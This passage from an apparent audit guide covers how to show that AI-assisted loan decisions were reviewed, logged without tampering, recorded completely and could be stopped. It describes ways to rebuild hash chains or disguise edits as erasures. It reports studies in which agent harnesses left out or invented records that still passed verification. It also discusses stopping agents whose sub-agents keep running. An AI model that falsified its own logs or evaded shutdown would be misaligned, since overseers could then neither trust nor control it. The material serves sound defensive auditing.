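The override rate can't show how well an officer reviews cases, because it depends on both the model's error rate and the share of errors the reviewer catches. An officer who catches every error from a good model can have the same override rate as one who misses nine in ten errors from a poor model.

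A planted-error test can help estimate how many of the model's errors an officer missed. If an officer made 10 correct overrides and catches 30% of the planted errors, the model probably made about 33 errors, and the officer missed 23 of them. The interval of 12% to 54% for the detection rate gives a range of roughly 18 to 84 errors. That range is wide, but even its lower end is well above the 10 errors the lender would have counted from the overrides alone. An auditor could narrow it by having a second officer, who doesn't know the system's recommendation, decide a random sample of the same cases.

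### Every action or a defined batch

Requiring people to approve every action can leave them too little time to review each one. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* describes a hypothetical insurer that uses AI to increase its output from 1,000 to 5,000 decisions a week while its review team stays the same size. If reviewers previously had ten minutes for each decision, they would now have two, though the insurer could still say that a human approved every decision.

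*Counting the Bandages* (2026) calculates when a full check is worth the time. In its example, checking all of an item takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes 10 hours, so full checking saves time when more than 4.5% of items contain an error (27 minutes ÷ 600 minutes). This assumes that a full check catches every error. For a reviewer who catches only 30% of errors, the threshold rises to 15%. The paper tested its predictions on an AI reviewer, which caught 32% of errors after looking at one line of a financial statement, 48% after three lines and all of them after nine. Human reviewers may behave differently. A lender using this calculation should also count the harm a wrong decline does to the applicant, which doesn't appear in the lender's own accounts.

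Batch approval works well for actions that are alike and easy to correct. Suppose the lender's agent wants to send 200 payment reminders. An officer who spends half an hour checking the template, the rule for choosing recipients and 20 of the finished emails will probably notice more than an officer who clicks "approve" 200 times. The approval should cover only that template and recipient list, and any email that differs should go back to the officer. Cigna's doctors also signed off in batches, but each claim depended on the patient's medical circumstances, which nobody could judge from a list.

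Loan declines are more like the claims than the reminders. If the lender can't give an officer enough time for each one, it would do better to call the declines automated and give applicants a genuine way to have a person reconsider. That is more honest than an approval step that officers can only click through, and the ICO explicitly allows employers this choice if they apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

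### Evidence of Hallam's review

The lender could support Hallam's approval record with this answer:

> Hallam opened the application at 15:09 on 4 March 2026 and the employer's letter at 15:13. Our telephone log shows a six-minute call to the employer at 15:18. Hallam's reason includes the start date of the permanent contract, and its text appears in no other file. In a test in January, Hallam caught 14 of 20 planted errors (70%, with a 95% interval of 46% to 88%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 100 sound files.

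That is good evidence of a real review in this case, but it says little about the declines that officers confirmed. If the lender had no better evidence for those than a click, the auditor might report this finding:

The lender could not show that officers reviewed the 340 declines they confirmed in March 2026. Officers confirmed 290 of them within five seconds of opening the file, and in 310 cases nobody opened the applicant's payslips. The lender should either give officers enough time and information to review each decline, or treat these decisions as automated and tell applicants how to have a person reconsider them. It should also have someone decide a random sample of the 340 again without seeing the system's recommendation.

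## Has the record been altered since it was written?

The version stamp, the approval and the times Hallam opened each document all come from logs that were six months old when the auditor read them. The lender can show that nobody has changed those logs since March only if an outside party has held a fingerprint of them since then. A fingerprint kept by the lender is much weaker evidence, because anyone who controls the whole log can change it and recalculate the fingerprint to match.

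Suppose Hallam's approval limit had expired before 4 March, and a manager discovers this in August. A well-meaning database administrator could edit the entry to name the credit manager, whose limit covered the loan. The administrator could also delete the entry or add a ratification backdated to 5 March. A supplier that hosts the log could do the same, as could an intruder with an administrator's password. Access controls keep most other people from changing the log, but they do little to stop the person who manages those controls.

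### Three linked entries

A hash chain makes edits visible by using each entry's hash to calculate the next one. If *e*ᵢ is entry number *i*, its hash is:

*h*ᵢ = SHA-256(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and its output is usually written as 64 characters. The sign ‖ means that the software joins the previous hash and the new entry end to end, and *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. The lender's chain might contain these entries, with made-up hashes of only four characters:

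| Entry | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 March, 14:07: system declined the application, score 610 | 3f9a |
| 2 | 4 March, 15:30: Ruth Hallam approved €8,000 | b27c |
| 3 | 5 March, 10:12: payments team paid out €8,000 | 60e1 |

The administrator now replaces Hallam's name in entry 2 with the credit manager's. Anyone who recalculates the hash of entry 2 gets, say, 94d5, which doesn't match the stored b27c. The administrator can overwrite b27c with 94d5, but the software used b27c to calculate the hash of entry 3, so that hash would no longer match.

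Harmless differences, such as an extra space or a different order of fields, also change a hash, so the software has to put every entry into one fixed format before hashing it. The system that Shaw tested uses a published format.

### Why the chain needs an outside copy

The administrator can also recalculate every hash from entry 2 to the end, and the rebuilt chain would pass every check. Based on the performance figures in *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for AI agents, this would take about two minutes for a million entries. If the lender also signed each entry, the administrator would need the signing key, and the same job would take about half an hour.

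A checkpoint solves this problem. Every evening at 18:00, the lender's software signs a statement of the number of entries, the latest hash and the time, and sends it to an outside firm. In September the auditor gets the 4 March checkpoint from that firm, recalculates the chain up to the same entry, and compares the two hashes. If anyone has changed a single character in those entries since the checkpoint, the hashes will differ, and the administrator can't make them match without also changing the firm's copy.

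The protection starts only when the firm receives the checkpoint. Hallam approved the loan at 15:30, so someone could have altered the entry until 18:00 without leaving a trace. Hourly checkpoints would have shortened that window to half an hour. Brömme notes, however, that frequent checkpoints cost more and reveal more about the organisation's activity.

The outside copy also exposes the removal of the newest entries, known as a truncation attack. If a log has 5,000 entries and someone deletes the last 200, the other 4,800 still form a valid chain. A checkpoint that lists 5,000 entries would reveal the deletion if the lender sent it before the entries were deleted. Crashes can also remove recent entries and leave a valid chain. When Shaw deliberately used a database setting that risks losing recent writes, crashes erased seven decisions that clients had already received, and every chain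 still verified.

Restoring an old backup also leaves a shorter but valid log, and Beshane's prototype does not protect against that by itself. It does not stop the holder of the signing key from keeping two versions of the log, one for the auditor and one for the regulator. Each version would verify, so the auditor and regulator would have to compare checkpoints to notice the difference. The prototype does give a signed receipt to whoever requested a decision, so a payments team that kept the receipt for Hallam's approval could later insist on seeing the matching entry.

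### One entry among a million

To check one entry in an ordinary chain against a checkpoint, the auditor needs the other entries, including those about other applicants. A Merkle tree avoids this. The software hashes each entry, then repeatedly joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair until one hash remains, called the root. The checkpoint contains the root.

If the log has four entries, A to D, the lender can prove that B is in it by supplying the hash of A and the combined hash of C and D. The auditor hashes B, combines the result with A's hash, combines that with the hash for C and D, and should get the root. Each time the log doubles, the proof needs one more hash. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, which fit into 640 bytes.

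Merkle trees need little computing time. In Beshane's tests, building and signing a tree over 100,000 records took 97 milliseconds, and checking one proof took about four microseconds. *Right to History* (2026) cites the public logs of website certificates, which use Merkle trees for billions of certificates.

Those logs also provide consistency proofs, which show that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older version, in the same order. The lender's outside firm could request a proof every evening and learn of an August edit the same day, instead of storing checkpoints that nobody compares until September.

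### Timestamps and write-once storage

A timestamp authority signs a hash together with the current time. The lender sends it only the hash of a checkpoint, so the authority learns nothing about applicants. As in the lender's policy history, this rules out entries invented months later. Sharif estimates that each request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, which is a good reason to timestamp checkpoints rather than every entry.

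*Mandato* (2026), which describes a log for AI agents, explains that under the EU's eIDAS regulation, "qualified" timestamps from approved providers give a checkpoint a presumption of integrity. Anyone who disputes its integrity then has to produce evidence against it. But the lender could obtain timestamps for two versions of its log and later destroy one, so it still needs an outsider to keep every checkpoint.

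Write-once storage blocks changes and deletions until a set date, so it preserves the original text, which a hash cannot do. If the chain breaks at entry 2, the auditor knows that something is wrong there but can't recover Hallam's name from the hash. Sharif recommends keeping a searchable copy for daily work and an append-only copy that someone else runs, such as a compliance team or an outside auditor, and comparing the two hourly or daily. The auditor should ask who can shorten the storage period or lift the lock.

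### What can go wrong by September

Suppose the lender replaced its signing key on 1 June. To check the March signatures, the auditor needs the old public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. If the lender archived only the new public key, genuine checkpoints will look invalid. Losing the old private key doesn't affect existing signatures, but a thief who copied it could sign a false checkpoint and date it March. The outside firm's copies and the timestamps would expose the forgery. Beshane leaves key replacement and revocation to future work, so the lender should ask any supplier of a similar system how it handles them.

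Moving the log to new storage can break the hash chain even if nobody has tampered with the record. If the new database shortens "14:07:00" to "14:07", the hash of that entry no longer matches. The lender should copy the original files byte for byte, verify the chain before and after the move, and keep the old copy until the results agree.

Renaming a field in old entries, such as "score" to "credit_score", breaks the chain. Engineers should use the new name only in new entries and put a format version in each one. Records in Sharif's own format contain no format version, even though the August 2026 revision made a field mandatory that did not exist in the March version. A checker that follows the August rules would therefore reject an intact log from March.

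Clocks also drift, and Sharif requires an alert when the error exceeds 100 milliseconds. Suppose an engineer corrected server A's clock after it had been running three minutes fast. The next entry could have an earlier time than the one before it, which Sharif's verification rules treat as a failure. The chain would still show the order in which the software wrote the entries, and a note of the clock correction would explain the earlier time.

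### When the lender has deleted the log

A lender that kept its logs only for the AI Act's six-month minimum could have deleted the March entries days before the auditor asked for them. The outside firm would still have the checkpoint, which shows how many entries the log contained but not their contents. The auditor could then confirm that Hallam's approval was genuine only if the payments team had kept a copy of it together with its Merkle proof.

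Sharif recommends keeping the logs of high-risk systems for at least 12 months to allow for audits and investigations. Storage is inexpensive, since Sharif estimates that an agent writing 10,000 records a day produces about 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. Privacy is a better reason than storage cost for deleting logs early.

Deleting a whole month of entries under a written rule is not tampering, but deleting only one applicant's entries and citing the same rule might be. The auditor should ask for the rule, the date someone approved it, and a record of what each deletion removed. The lender needs to keep the hash of the last deleted entry, since the remaining chain starts from it. Once a complaint or audit is under way, the lender should suspend deletion of the records concerned.

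### Logs that a supplier holds

Outsourcing storage does not remove these risks. The SEC (2023), the US securities regulator, sanctioned J.P. Morgan Securities for deleting about 47 million electronic communications from early 2018, held in about 8,700 mailboxes. According to the SEC's account, quoted by NBC Chicago, employees ran deletion tasks while troubleshooting in June 2019. Based on the archiving supplier's claims, they believed that the records they had to keep for three years were safe, but the supplier "did not apply the default retention settings" in one email domain. The deletions were discovered that October.

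A hash chain might have revealed the loss sooner, but it would not have restored the messages. Our lender could have tested its supplier's promise by trying to delete a dummy record. The lender should also keep its own copy of important entries.

If the supplier's model misread a payslip, the supplier has a motive to change the log. The lender can act as the outsider by receiving a daily checkpoint of the log. The contract should give the lender the full log in its original format, warning before any deletion, and a handover when the contract ends.

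### Erasing an applicant's data

An unalterable log conflicts with the GDPR, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. The European Data Protection Board, the body of EU data protection authorities, addresses this in EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026). A blockchain is a hash-chained log that several parties hold in common. The lender's private log is not one, but it faces the same difficulty, and the usual remedies are similar:

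| Remedy | What stays in the log | What the lender deletes | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salted or keyed hash | A hash of the data mixed with a long random secret | The data and the secret | Fails if someone copied the secret |
| Encryption | The encrypted data | The key | Someone may have copied the key, or may later break the cipher |
| Commitment | A value that reveals nothing about the data by itself | The data and the random value needed to check it | Works only with a suitable method and if no copies survive |
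| Tombstone | A deletion notice and the hash of the original entry | The entry's content | Can hide an entry that someone wanted to remove |

The law still applies to personal data after it is hashed or encrypted. The EDPB treats the results as personal data and does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to comply. It recommends keeping the data outside the chain, and choosing another technology if an organisation does not need the strong integrity a chain provides. An organisation can sometimes correct an error by adding an entry that cancels the old one, much as the lender did with its policy history for server C.

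Tombstones come from Sharif's draft. Because the entry after a tombstone still contains the original entry's hash, a checker can accept the changed content. An administrator could exploit this by replacing Hallam's approval with a tombstone that cites the GDPR. The outside checkpoint would still match because the original hash remains. The auditor should therefore compare every tombstone with a separate register of erasure requests.

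Sharif also lets a tombstone keep an unsalted hash of the erased content and argues that nobody can reverse the hash. This claim is too optimistic for short, predictable content such as a three-digit credit score. The EDPB considers unsalted hashes generally insufficient for personal data on a public blockchain.

Erasure can usually wait until any legally required retention period has ended. After erasure, the auditor can confirm that an entry existed but can't re-run the decision, so the lender should work out how long it expects to face questions about the decision and then set the deletion date.

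### The Agent Audit Trail draft

The current version of Sharif's draft dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. It requires 12 fields in each record, including the agent's identity and software version, the type of action, the outcome and the time. Each record also contains the hash of the record before it. The newest record is therefore unprotected until another follows, unless the agent signs it.

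Each session, one continuous run of an agent's work, has its own chain. The chain should end with a closing record that includes the number of records and a combined hash. Deleting an entire session would not break any link, so the lender needs to store the combined hashes elsewhere. Sharif recommends this, but the lender should treat it as essential.

The format would also leave gaps in the lender's answers. The policy identifier is optional, so a log could comply with the draft without showing that version 13 applied. An override can include a reason, but Sharif recommends a pseudonym or role in place of the person's name. The lender would need to keep the list that identifies Hallam for as long as it keeps the log. The draft also forbids raw input data, so the lender would have to keep the score of 610 elsewhere, as with Beshane's prototype.

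Sharif's summary of the law is unreliable. The August version still gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the AI Act fully applies, although the EU had already postponed the high-risk duties. It attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12, but that rule is in Articles 19 and 26. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on life cycle processes, but the standard covers logging. A lender should not use the draft's compliance checklist as legal advice.

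The draft is one person's proposal. Sharif hopes it will become an internet standard, but in June 2026 the IETF's status page listed no group responsible for the earlier version. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a competing system, criticises an IETF draft, apparently this one, for having no Merkle trees, no way to disclose only part of a record, and no evaluation. The August version adds optional outside timestamps and a few performance figures but otherwise leaves those gaps.

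There is no agreed format, only several rival drafts. *SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) proposed that an independent party hold the evidence, because an operator can change its own logs, but that version expired in October. In the IETF's *AGTP-LOG* (2026), the platform that runs the log signs the entries, which prevents an agent from forging its own trail but would not stop a dishonest platform. Another draft on the IETF website sets out a general architecture for auditing agents. Until a format is agreed, the lender's safest choice is one it can export and explain.

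### How an auditor verifies the chain

1. Export the log personally, in its original format, and get the rules for that format.
2. Get the checkpoints from the outside firm, and the public keys from a source independent of the log.
3. Test the verification tool by changing one character in a copy of the log. The tool should report a break.
4. Recalculate every hash in the real log, and check for missing entry numbers and times that run backwards.
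5. Compare the number of entries and the hash with each checkpoint, and verify the signatures and timestamps.
6. Find the entries for the decision and the override, and make sure that a checkpoint covers them.

The auditor should use a tool that the lender did not write. Shaw checked each chain with three independent tools, one of which works on an exported log without access to the database.

The auditor should find out why a check failed before alleging tampering. Sharif tells checkers to flag any broken chain as tampered with, but also lists crashes and damaged storage among the causes. The auditor should find the first entry that fails, compare it with the write-once copy, and ask what the lender was doing with its systems at the time.

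A pass supports a narrower conclusion than many people expect:

| What passed | What it establishes | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hashes match each other | The entries form a consistent chain | Someone with full control may have rebuilt it |
| The log matches the outside checkpoint | Nobody has changed the covered entries since the firm received it | Someone may have changed them earlier |
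| The signature is valid | Someone with the key signed the checkpoint | A thief may have had the key |
| The timestamp is valid | The checkpoint existed by that time | The times inside the entries may be false |

None of these checks shows that an entry was true. If the model misread a payslip, the wrong income figure will pass as easily as a correct one. The checks also cannot reveal an event the log never recorded, as Zhao points out.

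### The lender's proof

The lender could give the auditor this answer:

> Nobody has changed the entries for the decline and the override since 18:00 on 4 March 2026. At that time we sent a signed checkpoint to an outside firm, which still has it. The log you exported on 10 September has the same hash and number of entries up to that point. A qualified timestamp confirms the checkpoint existed at 18:01. We replaced our signing key on 1 June, and the firm also holds the old public key. We moved the log to new storage in July and verified it before and after the move. We keep decision logs for three years.

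The chain cannot rule out a change between 15:30 and 18:00 on 4 March. For the override, the authorisation server's separate record of Hallam's grant helps to cover that gap. If the lender had kept all the checkpoints itself, the auditor might report this finding:

The lender could not show that its decision log had not been altered since March 2026. The hash chain verified, but the same two administrators controlled the log, the signing key and every checkpoint, so they could have changed the log and rebuilt the chain and checkpoints to match. The auditor found no evidence that they did. The lender should send a checkpoint to an outside party at least once a day, move the signing key out of the administrators' control, and keep a write-once copy of the log that another team manages.

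## Does the record contain everything that happened?

A log can pass every check for tampering and still lack a decision, because an entry the software never saved leaves no break in the hash chain. The lender's own software can easily lose entries this way. According to Shaw, Open Policy Agent (OPA) holds its decision log in memory, uploads it periodically, and drops the oldest events when the memory set aside for them is full. If a server crashes between uploads, the entries it was holding never reach the chain.

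To judge whether a log is complete, an auditor needs a list of what it should contain. Under NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, organisations specify which types of event a system must log and explain why those are adequate for investigating incidents later. The lender's list might include every decision, override, policy activation and logging failure.

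### An approval that nobody logged

Suppose every approval in the lender's April log has a score of at least 620. Zhao compares two possible histories, as in the proof about clicks, to show that such a log alone cannot support the claim that every approval in April met the minimum. Applied to the lender, the argument runs as follows:

1. In one possible April, the log is complete and every approval met the minimum.
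2. In another, everything is the same except that the system also approved an applicant who scored 590, and the log has no entry for that approval.
3. If the extra approval left no trace in any other record the auditor can get, the auditor reads exactly the same files in both cases.
4. The same files must lead to the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second April, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
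5. The only verdict that is never wrong is "undecidable".

The auditor needs a record that would differ between the two Aprils. Signatures and outside checkpoints don't help, because they would also be identical in both. If every loan has to go through a payments system that the lending team doesn't control, that system would show a payment to the applicant who scored 590.

The proof assumes that the people being audited may leave actions out of their own records but never record an action that didn't happen. Like the proof about clicks, it also assumes that the independent records are accurate and that the people being audited can't tamper with them. The auditor must reach the verdict from the records alone. Zhao's result is a minimum requirement, so an audit that meets it can still fail. For example, if branch staff could also pay out loans by bank transfer, the payments system would not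 be enough to show whether the record is complete.

### Why one exception is enough

The lender's claim that every approval in March followed version 13 is different, because the log already contains one that didn't, made by server C at 14:09 on 4 March. No missing entry could make that approval comply, so the claim is false however many entries are missing from the log.

The auditor needs to be sure that the approval took place. Zhao ensures this in the proof by assuming that nobody invents entries, but in a real audit it is safer to find the payment to that applicant as well.

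### Records written by the agent's own software

An AI agent's log usually comes from its harness, the software that passes messages between the model and its tools. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting that software. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept only a log that the software wrote about itself.

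The researchers then gave one harness, a coding tool called aider, a hash chain and made it write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never written. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the harness calculated the hashes from the false records. The researchers also kept a separate log, outside the harness's control, of its traffic with the model and the programs it started. Checking each log against the other revealed all 28 false records.

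The 14 invented sentences are a good reason not to rely too heavily on Zhao's assumption that agents leave things out but never make them up. Omissions also happen without any dishonesty. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran as released, omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs. When the model called several tools at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, yet each record still looked orderly.

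Careful reading is a poor substitute for a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 records and asked readers whether anyone had changed them:

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Most discerning AI model | 49% | 5% |
| Human panel, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

In a stricter test, the researchers fixed their comparison rules before any of the records existed. Comparing the two logs then caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. However, the outside log recorded whether the last program in a run reported success or failure, but not what that program printed. Whoever runs the outside log could also rewrite it. To check for that, the researchers retrieved the model supplier's copies of 708 calls, and every one matched. An auditor of the lender could similarly ask the payslip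 model's supplier for its copies, if it keeps them.

### Saving the record before answering

The lender could also lose fewer entries by having its software save each record before giving an answer. Beshane explains that a system that answers first cannot guarantee that its records survive, because a crash immediately afterwards can erase all evidence of the decision.

Shaw tested a policy decision point that saves first. If it can't save the record, it refuses to give a decision. Shaw caused 13 kinds of fault, including crashing the database, freezing it, cutting its network connection and filling its storage. Each kind of fault had five runs, and five more runs had no fault, for a total of 70 runs and 155,946 requests. The test client kept its own list of the answers it received, and Shaw compared this list with the log after every run:

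| What the client received | Requests |
|---|---|
| A decision | 125,112 |
| A refusal to decide | 29,166 |
| No answer | 1,668 |

All 125,112 decisions were in the log. None appeared twice, and the log contained no decision that nobody had requested.

A result of zero could also mean that the comparison could not detect missing decisions. Shaw checked this with the riskier database setting, which reports a record as saved before it has reached the disk. Five crashes erased seven decisions, with at least one lost in each crash. Every hash chain still verified, so only the client's list revealed the losses. Auditors can ask a supplier for a similar test, in which the supplier deliberately loses records and shows that its completeness check detects the loss.

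The tests all ran on one laptop that was also in ordinary use. Shaw built both the system and the test, and assumed the operator was honest. He crashed programs but did not cut the power, and five runs of each fault are too few to rule out rare losses. The study also assumed that every action passed through the decision point, so an agent that bypassed it would have left no record.

### Recorded but not carried out

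Saving first creates a different problem for auditors because the log can contain decisions nobody acted on. In Shaw's tests, the log contained decisions for 287 requests that never got an answer. Another 4,548 decisions arrived more than two seconds after the request. The product's client library, which asks for permission on an application's behalf, stops waiting after two seconds. An application set to refuse when it gets no answer would have blocked those actions, but the log would still show that the system had allowed them.

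An entry in the lender's log with the result "approve" is evidence that the system reached that decision. To confirm that the applicant received the money, the auditor also needs the payment record. Counting log entries alone could overstate how many loans the system granted.

### The cost in speed

Shaw's system sustained a median of 58.5 decisions per second for one customer over five repetitions, with a range of 19.4 to 63.9, and answered 99% of them within half a second. Saving the record took about 45% of the server's time per decision when the system wasn't busy. Each entry needs the hash of the one before it, so a customer's entries have to be saved one at a time, and the queue grows much longer when the database is slow. With a delay of 50 milliseconds in each direction, the system delivered about one decision per second while the client was requesting 30.

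Beshane measured the cost of waiting for the disk more directly, using a small program that did little else:

| When the program answered | Requests per second | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| After handing the record to the operating system | 27,193 | 0.14 milliseconds |
| After the disk confirmed the record | About 242 | 16 milliseconds |

Waiting for the disk made Beshane's program about 112 times slower. In Shaw's system, skipping that wait raised the sustained rate only to 59.6 decisions per second, an increase within the normal variation between runs. Shaw's system probably already spent most of its time on other work, such as exchanging messages with the database. A supplier's claim that safe logging is too slow therefore needs a measurement from the supplier's own system.

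Speed is hardly a concern for our lender. If it received 2,612 applications in March, Shaw's laptop could have processed them all in 45 seconds, at 58.5 decisions per second. An agent that makes thousands of small decisions per second would be harder to accommodate. Beshane's program lets its operator choose the faster mode, but the signed receipt then includes a field indicating that the record might not survive a crash. An auditor should check for that field before relying on a receipt.

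### Block or continue when logging fails

Sooner or later, the lender's log will stop working. The system can then stop making decisions until the log recovers, or carry on without it. Ordinary database software already offers this choice. Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT (Transact-SQL)*, a manual page for its SQL Server database, lists three settings:

| Setting | If the database can't write to its audit log |
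|---|---|
| CONTINUE | It keeps working and does not keep the audit records |
| FAIL_OPERATION | It refuses any action that should leave an audit record |
| SHUTDOWN | It shuts down completely |

The default is CONTINUE, which Microsoft warns can allow unaudited activity. The product Shaw tested also continues by default. An auditor should inspect the setting, because a firm that never chose one probably has no protection against unaudited activity.

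NIST has a separate control for logging failures. In the version in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, an organisation must alert named people within a set time and then take further action it has chosen in advance. That action could be shutting the system down, but it could also be overwriting the oldest records, which would create a second gap. A stricter version, in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, requires a full or partial shutdown or a reduced service unless the organisation has another way to keep the log.

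Whether a system should keep making decisions when recording fails depends on what happens if it waits. A loan application can wait an hour for an officer, so the lender should block automatic decisions it can't record. A system that freezes stolen bank cards should probably continue, since an hour's pause could cost customers a lot of money.

A system that continues when its log fails should leave a gap marker, a record that an action went ahead without the usual log entry. The marker has to go somewhere other than the failed log. In Shaw's tests, the client library wrote the marker to a local disk before the action began and sent it on later. The lender's marker should include the application number, the server, the time, what the system did, and why there is no normal entry.

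Shaw also ran 17,810 calls through the client library, with crashes in some of the runs. None of the calls set to block ran without a recorded permission. Every call set to continue left a log entry or a gap marker, and 65 left both because the decision point recorded its answer after the client had given up waiting. An auditor who added the two together would count those 65 calls twice, so it is better to match entries to markers by identifier first. Shaw did not test what happens to the markers if the client itself crashes.

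### Matching declines with letters

The most practical way to look for missing entries is to compare two records of the same events. Suppose the lender's loan software sends each decline letter directly to an outside print firm, which posts it and keeps a copy. If the firm instead took its list from the decision log, any decline missing from the log would be missing from the letters too.

Of the 400 declines for low scores in the March log, officers reversed 60 before any letters went out, which leaves 340. The print firm's archive contains 343 letters giving a low score as the reason. A difference of three looks minor, but when the auditor matches the records by application number, only 336 pairs agree:

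| Direction | Unmatched | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| From the log to the letters | 4 declines | Two applicants withdrew before the letter went out. One letter went out on 1 April. One applicant never got a letter. |
| From the letters to the log | 7 letters | Two were for decisions made in February. One was a duplicate. Four were for declines on 18 March that are not in the log. |

Checking log entries against the letters tests whether recorded events happened, which auditors call occurrence. To test completeness, the auditor starts from the letters and looks for each one in the log. Both checks are needed because errors in opposite directions partly cancel out in the totals. Here, the totals differed by only three despite 11 mismatches. Five of those mismatches are real problems: the four missing entries, and the applicant who still doesn't know the result.

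Decline letters can't show that an approval is missing from the log, but the auditor can check for one using the intake system, which numbers every application when it arrives. Of the 2,612 applications in March, 2,599 have a logged decision and 7 were withdrawn before a decision. The remaining six include the four declines found through the letters. The payments system shows that the other two applicants received loans.

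All six applications went to server B on 18 March. The server lost contact with the log service at 11:02, kept deciding applications, and crashed at 12:10 with the six log entries still in memory.

### Entries missing from both records

Some organisations have no system that numbers every event. They can sometimes estimate how many events are missing from both records, using a method that biologists developed for counting wild animals. After removing the harmless mismatches, the lender has 337 declines in both records, one only in the log and four only in the letters. The log therefore caught 337 of the 341 declines that had letters, or 98.8%. If it caught the same share of declines without letters, the number missing from both is:

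(1 × 4) ÷ 337 ≈ 0.01

The estimate is practically zero, and the intake numbers confirm it. But the method works only if the two records lose events independently. If the crash on 18 March had wiped out the letters along with the log entries, the estimate would still have been close to zero.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of this method on AI agents. The test system replayed recorded sessions and shut down the services that carried its logs, so that on average 6.8% of actions appeared in no record. One estimate combined two activity logs with the final state of the agents' environment, such as which files and orders existed at the end. Its 95% range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. When the estimate used only the two activity logs, which the same outages had interrupted, the range contained the true number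 in just 10 of the 277 runs.

The success rate is a little less certain than it looks because Theodoro excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. If those count as failures, the result no longer clearly meets the study's own 90% target. The method can also fail without warning. In one simulation, losses were a fifth more likely for actions that the final state couldn't show. The range then contained the true number only 19% of the time, even though it was hardly wider than before.

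Theodoro concludes that people have to check the system's design for the conditions the estimate depends on, because the estimate won't show whether they are met. Among other things, the records need exact identifiers, at least two logs must list every action individually, and one record must differ in kind from the others. An auditor could use the estimate to decide whether to investigate further, but it can't identify the missing actions or show that they followed the policy. Numbering every application reliably provides much better evidence.

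### How to report a gap

A useful report of a gap in the record includes when the gap began and ended, which systems it affected, how many events are missing, and how the organisation knows that number. If nobody knows the number, the organisation should say so in the report. It should also explain what other records show about the missing events and which of the auditor's questions still have no answer.

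"We found no evidence of violations during the outage" is misleading if the log for that period is empty. The lender may add entries reconstructed from letters and payments, but it should label them as reconstructions and keep the date it wrote them.

For March, an honest answer could read:

> Our decision log for March 2026 is missing six decisions. The intake system numbered 2,612 applications. The log contains 2,599 decisions, and seven applicants withdrew before a decision. Server B decided the other six between 11:02 and 12:10 on 18 March, while it could not reach the log service, and then crashed before sending the entries. The loan software wrote a gap marker for each of the six at the time. Letters and payments show four declines and two approvals. We can't show which scores or policy version the server used. Officers decided all six applications again on 23 March. Since 24 March,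 the system has passed applications to staff whenever it can't save a record. The log does contain the decline at 14:07 and the override at 15:30 on 4 March.

If the lender had kept no gap markers and never compared its records, the auditor might report this finding:

The lender stated that its decision log for March 2026 was complete, but six decisions were missing. The hash chain verified and every outside checkpoint matched. The auditor found the gap by comparing the log with intake numbers, decline letters and payments, but could not determine whether the six decisions followed the credit policy. The lender should compare these records every month in both directions, stop automatic decisions when it cannot record them, and write a gap marker for any decision that goes ahead without a log entry.

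## What shows that a human can stop the system?

The best evidence that someone can stop an AI system is a record of someone stopping it, either in a real incident or in a timed drill on the live system. If the 620 in version 13 had been a typing error for 602, a complete log would only have helped the lender find people after it had wrongly declined them.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes a kill switch as a way to rapidly shut down processes that people believe are contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants have long used standardised versions. An AI system can be harder to shut down than a pump because its work may continue in queues, in other programs and at outside firms. The AI Act therefore refers to a halt "in a safe state", which requires more than switching off a server.

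### Six parts of a stop

Suppose the lender needs to stop both the system that decides loans and the agent that emails applicants' files to valuers:

| Part | At the lender | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause new decisions | All three servers stop deciding applications | Wrong declines continue |
| Cancel queued work | The loan software holds back letters and payments it hasn't sent | Applicants get letters about decisions the lender already knows are wrong |
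| Revoke credentials | The authorisation server withdraws the agent's tokens | The agent, or a copy of it, can still send files |
| End sub-agents | Engineers stop the helper programs that the agent started | A helper keeps contacting valuers |
| Reverse completed actions | Officers decide the affected applications again | People the system wrongly declined stay declined |
| Reach a safe state with a fallback | Staff decide applications by hand until the restart | Applicants wait with no idea when they will hear |

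According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal paper on controlling AI agents, revoking a credential also invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. This stops the agents only if other systems check for revocation. A mail gateway that checks only a token's signature and expiry time would keep accepting the agent's emails until the token expired, so the lender should use tokens that last minutes, not days.

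Revoking credentials doesn't necessarily stop the programs that hold them. The same paper cites an observation that stopping an agent may require action on each of its sub-agents. To act on each one, the lender needs a list of them. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends reliably tracking every process that an agent starts or delegates to others. The platform that launches the sub-agents should keep this list, since a faulty agent might omit some of them.

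It is usually better to freeze a misbehaving agent and copy its logs and memory before deleting it. In NVIDIA's OpenShell, software for running agents in isolation, a frozen agent cannot resume once its isolated environment is deleted.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns responsibility for reversing an agent's effects to whoever controls the environment it runs in, which could be the deployer, the platform provider or both. If the lender rents its agent platform, the contract should state who is responsible. Some actions can't be fully reversed. For example, a valuer that receives a file by mistake may have read it before the lender asks for it to be deleted.

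### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

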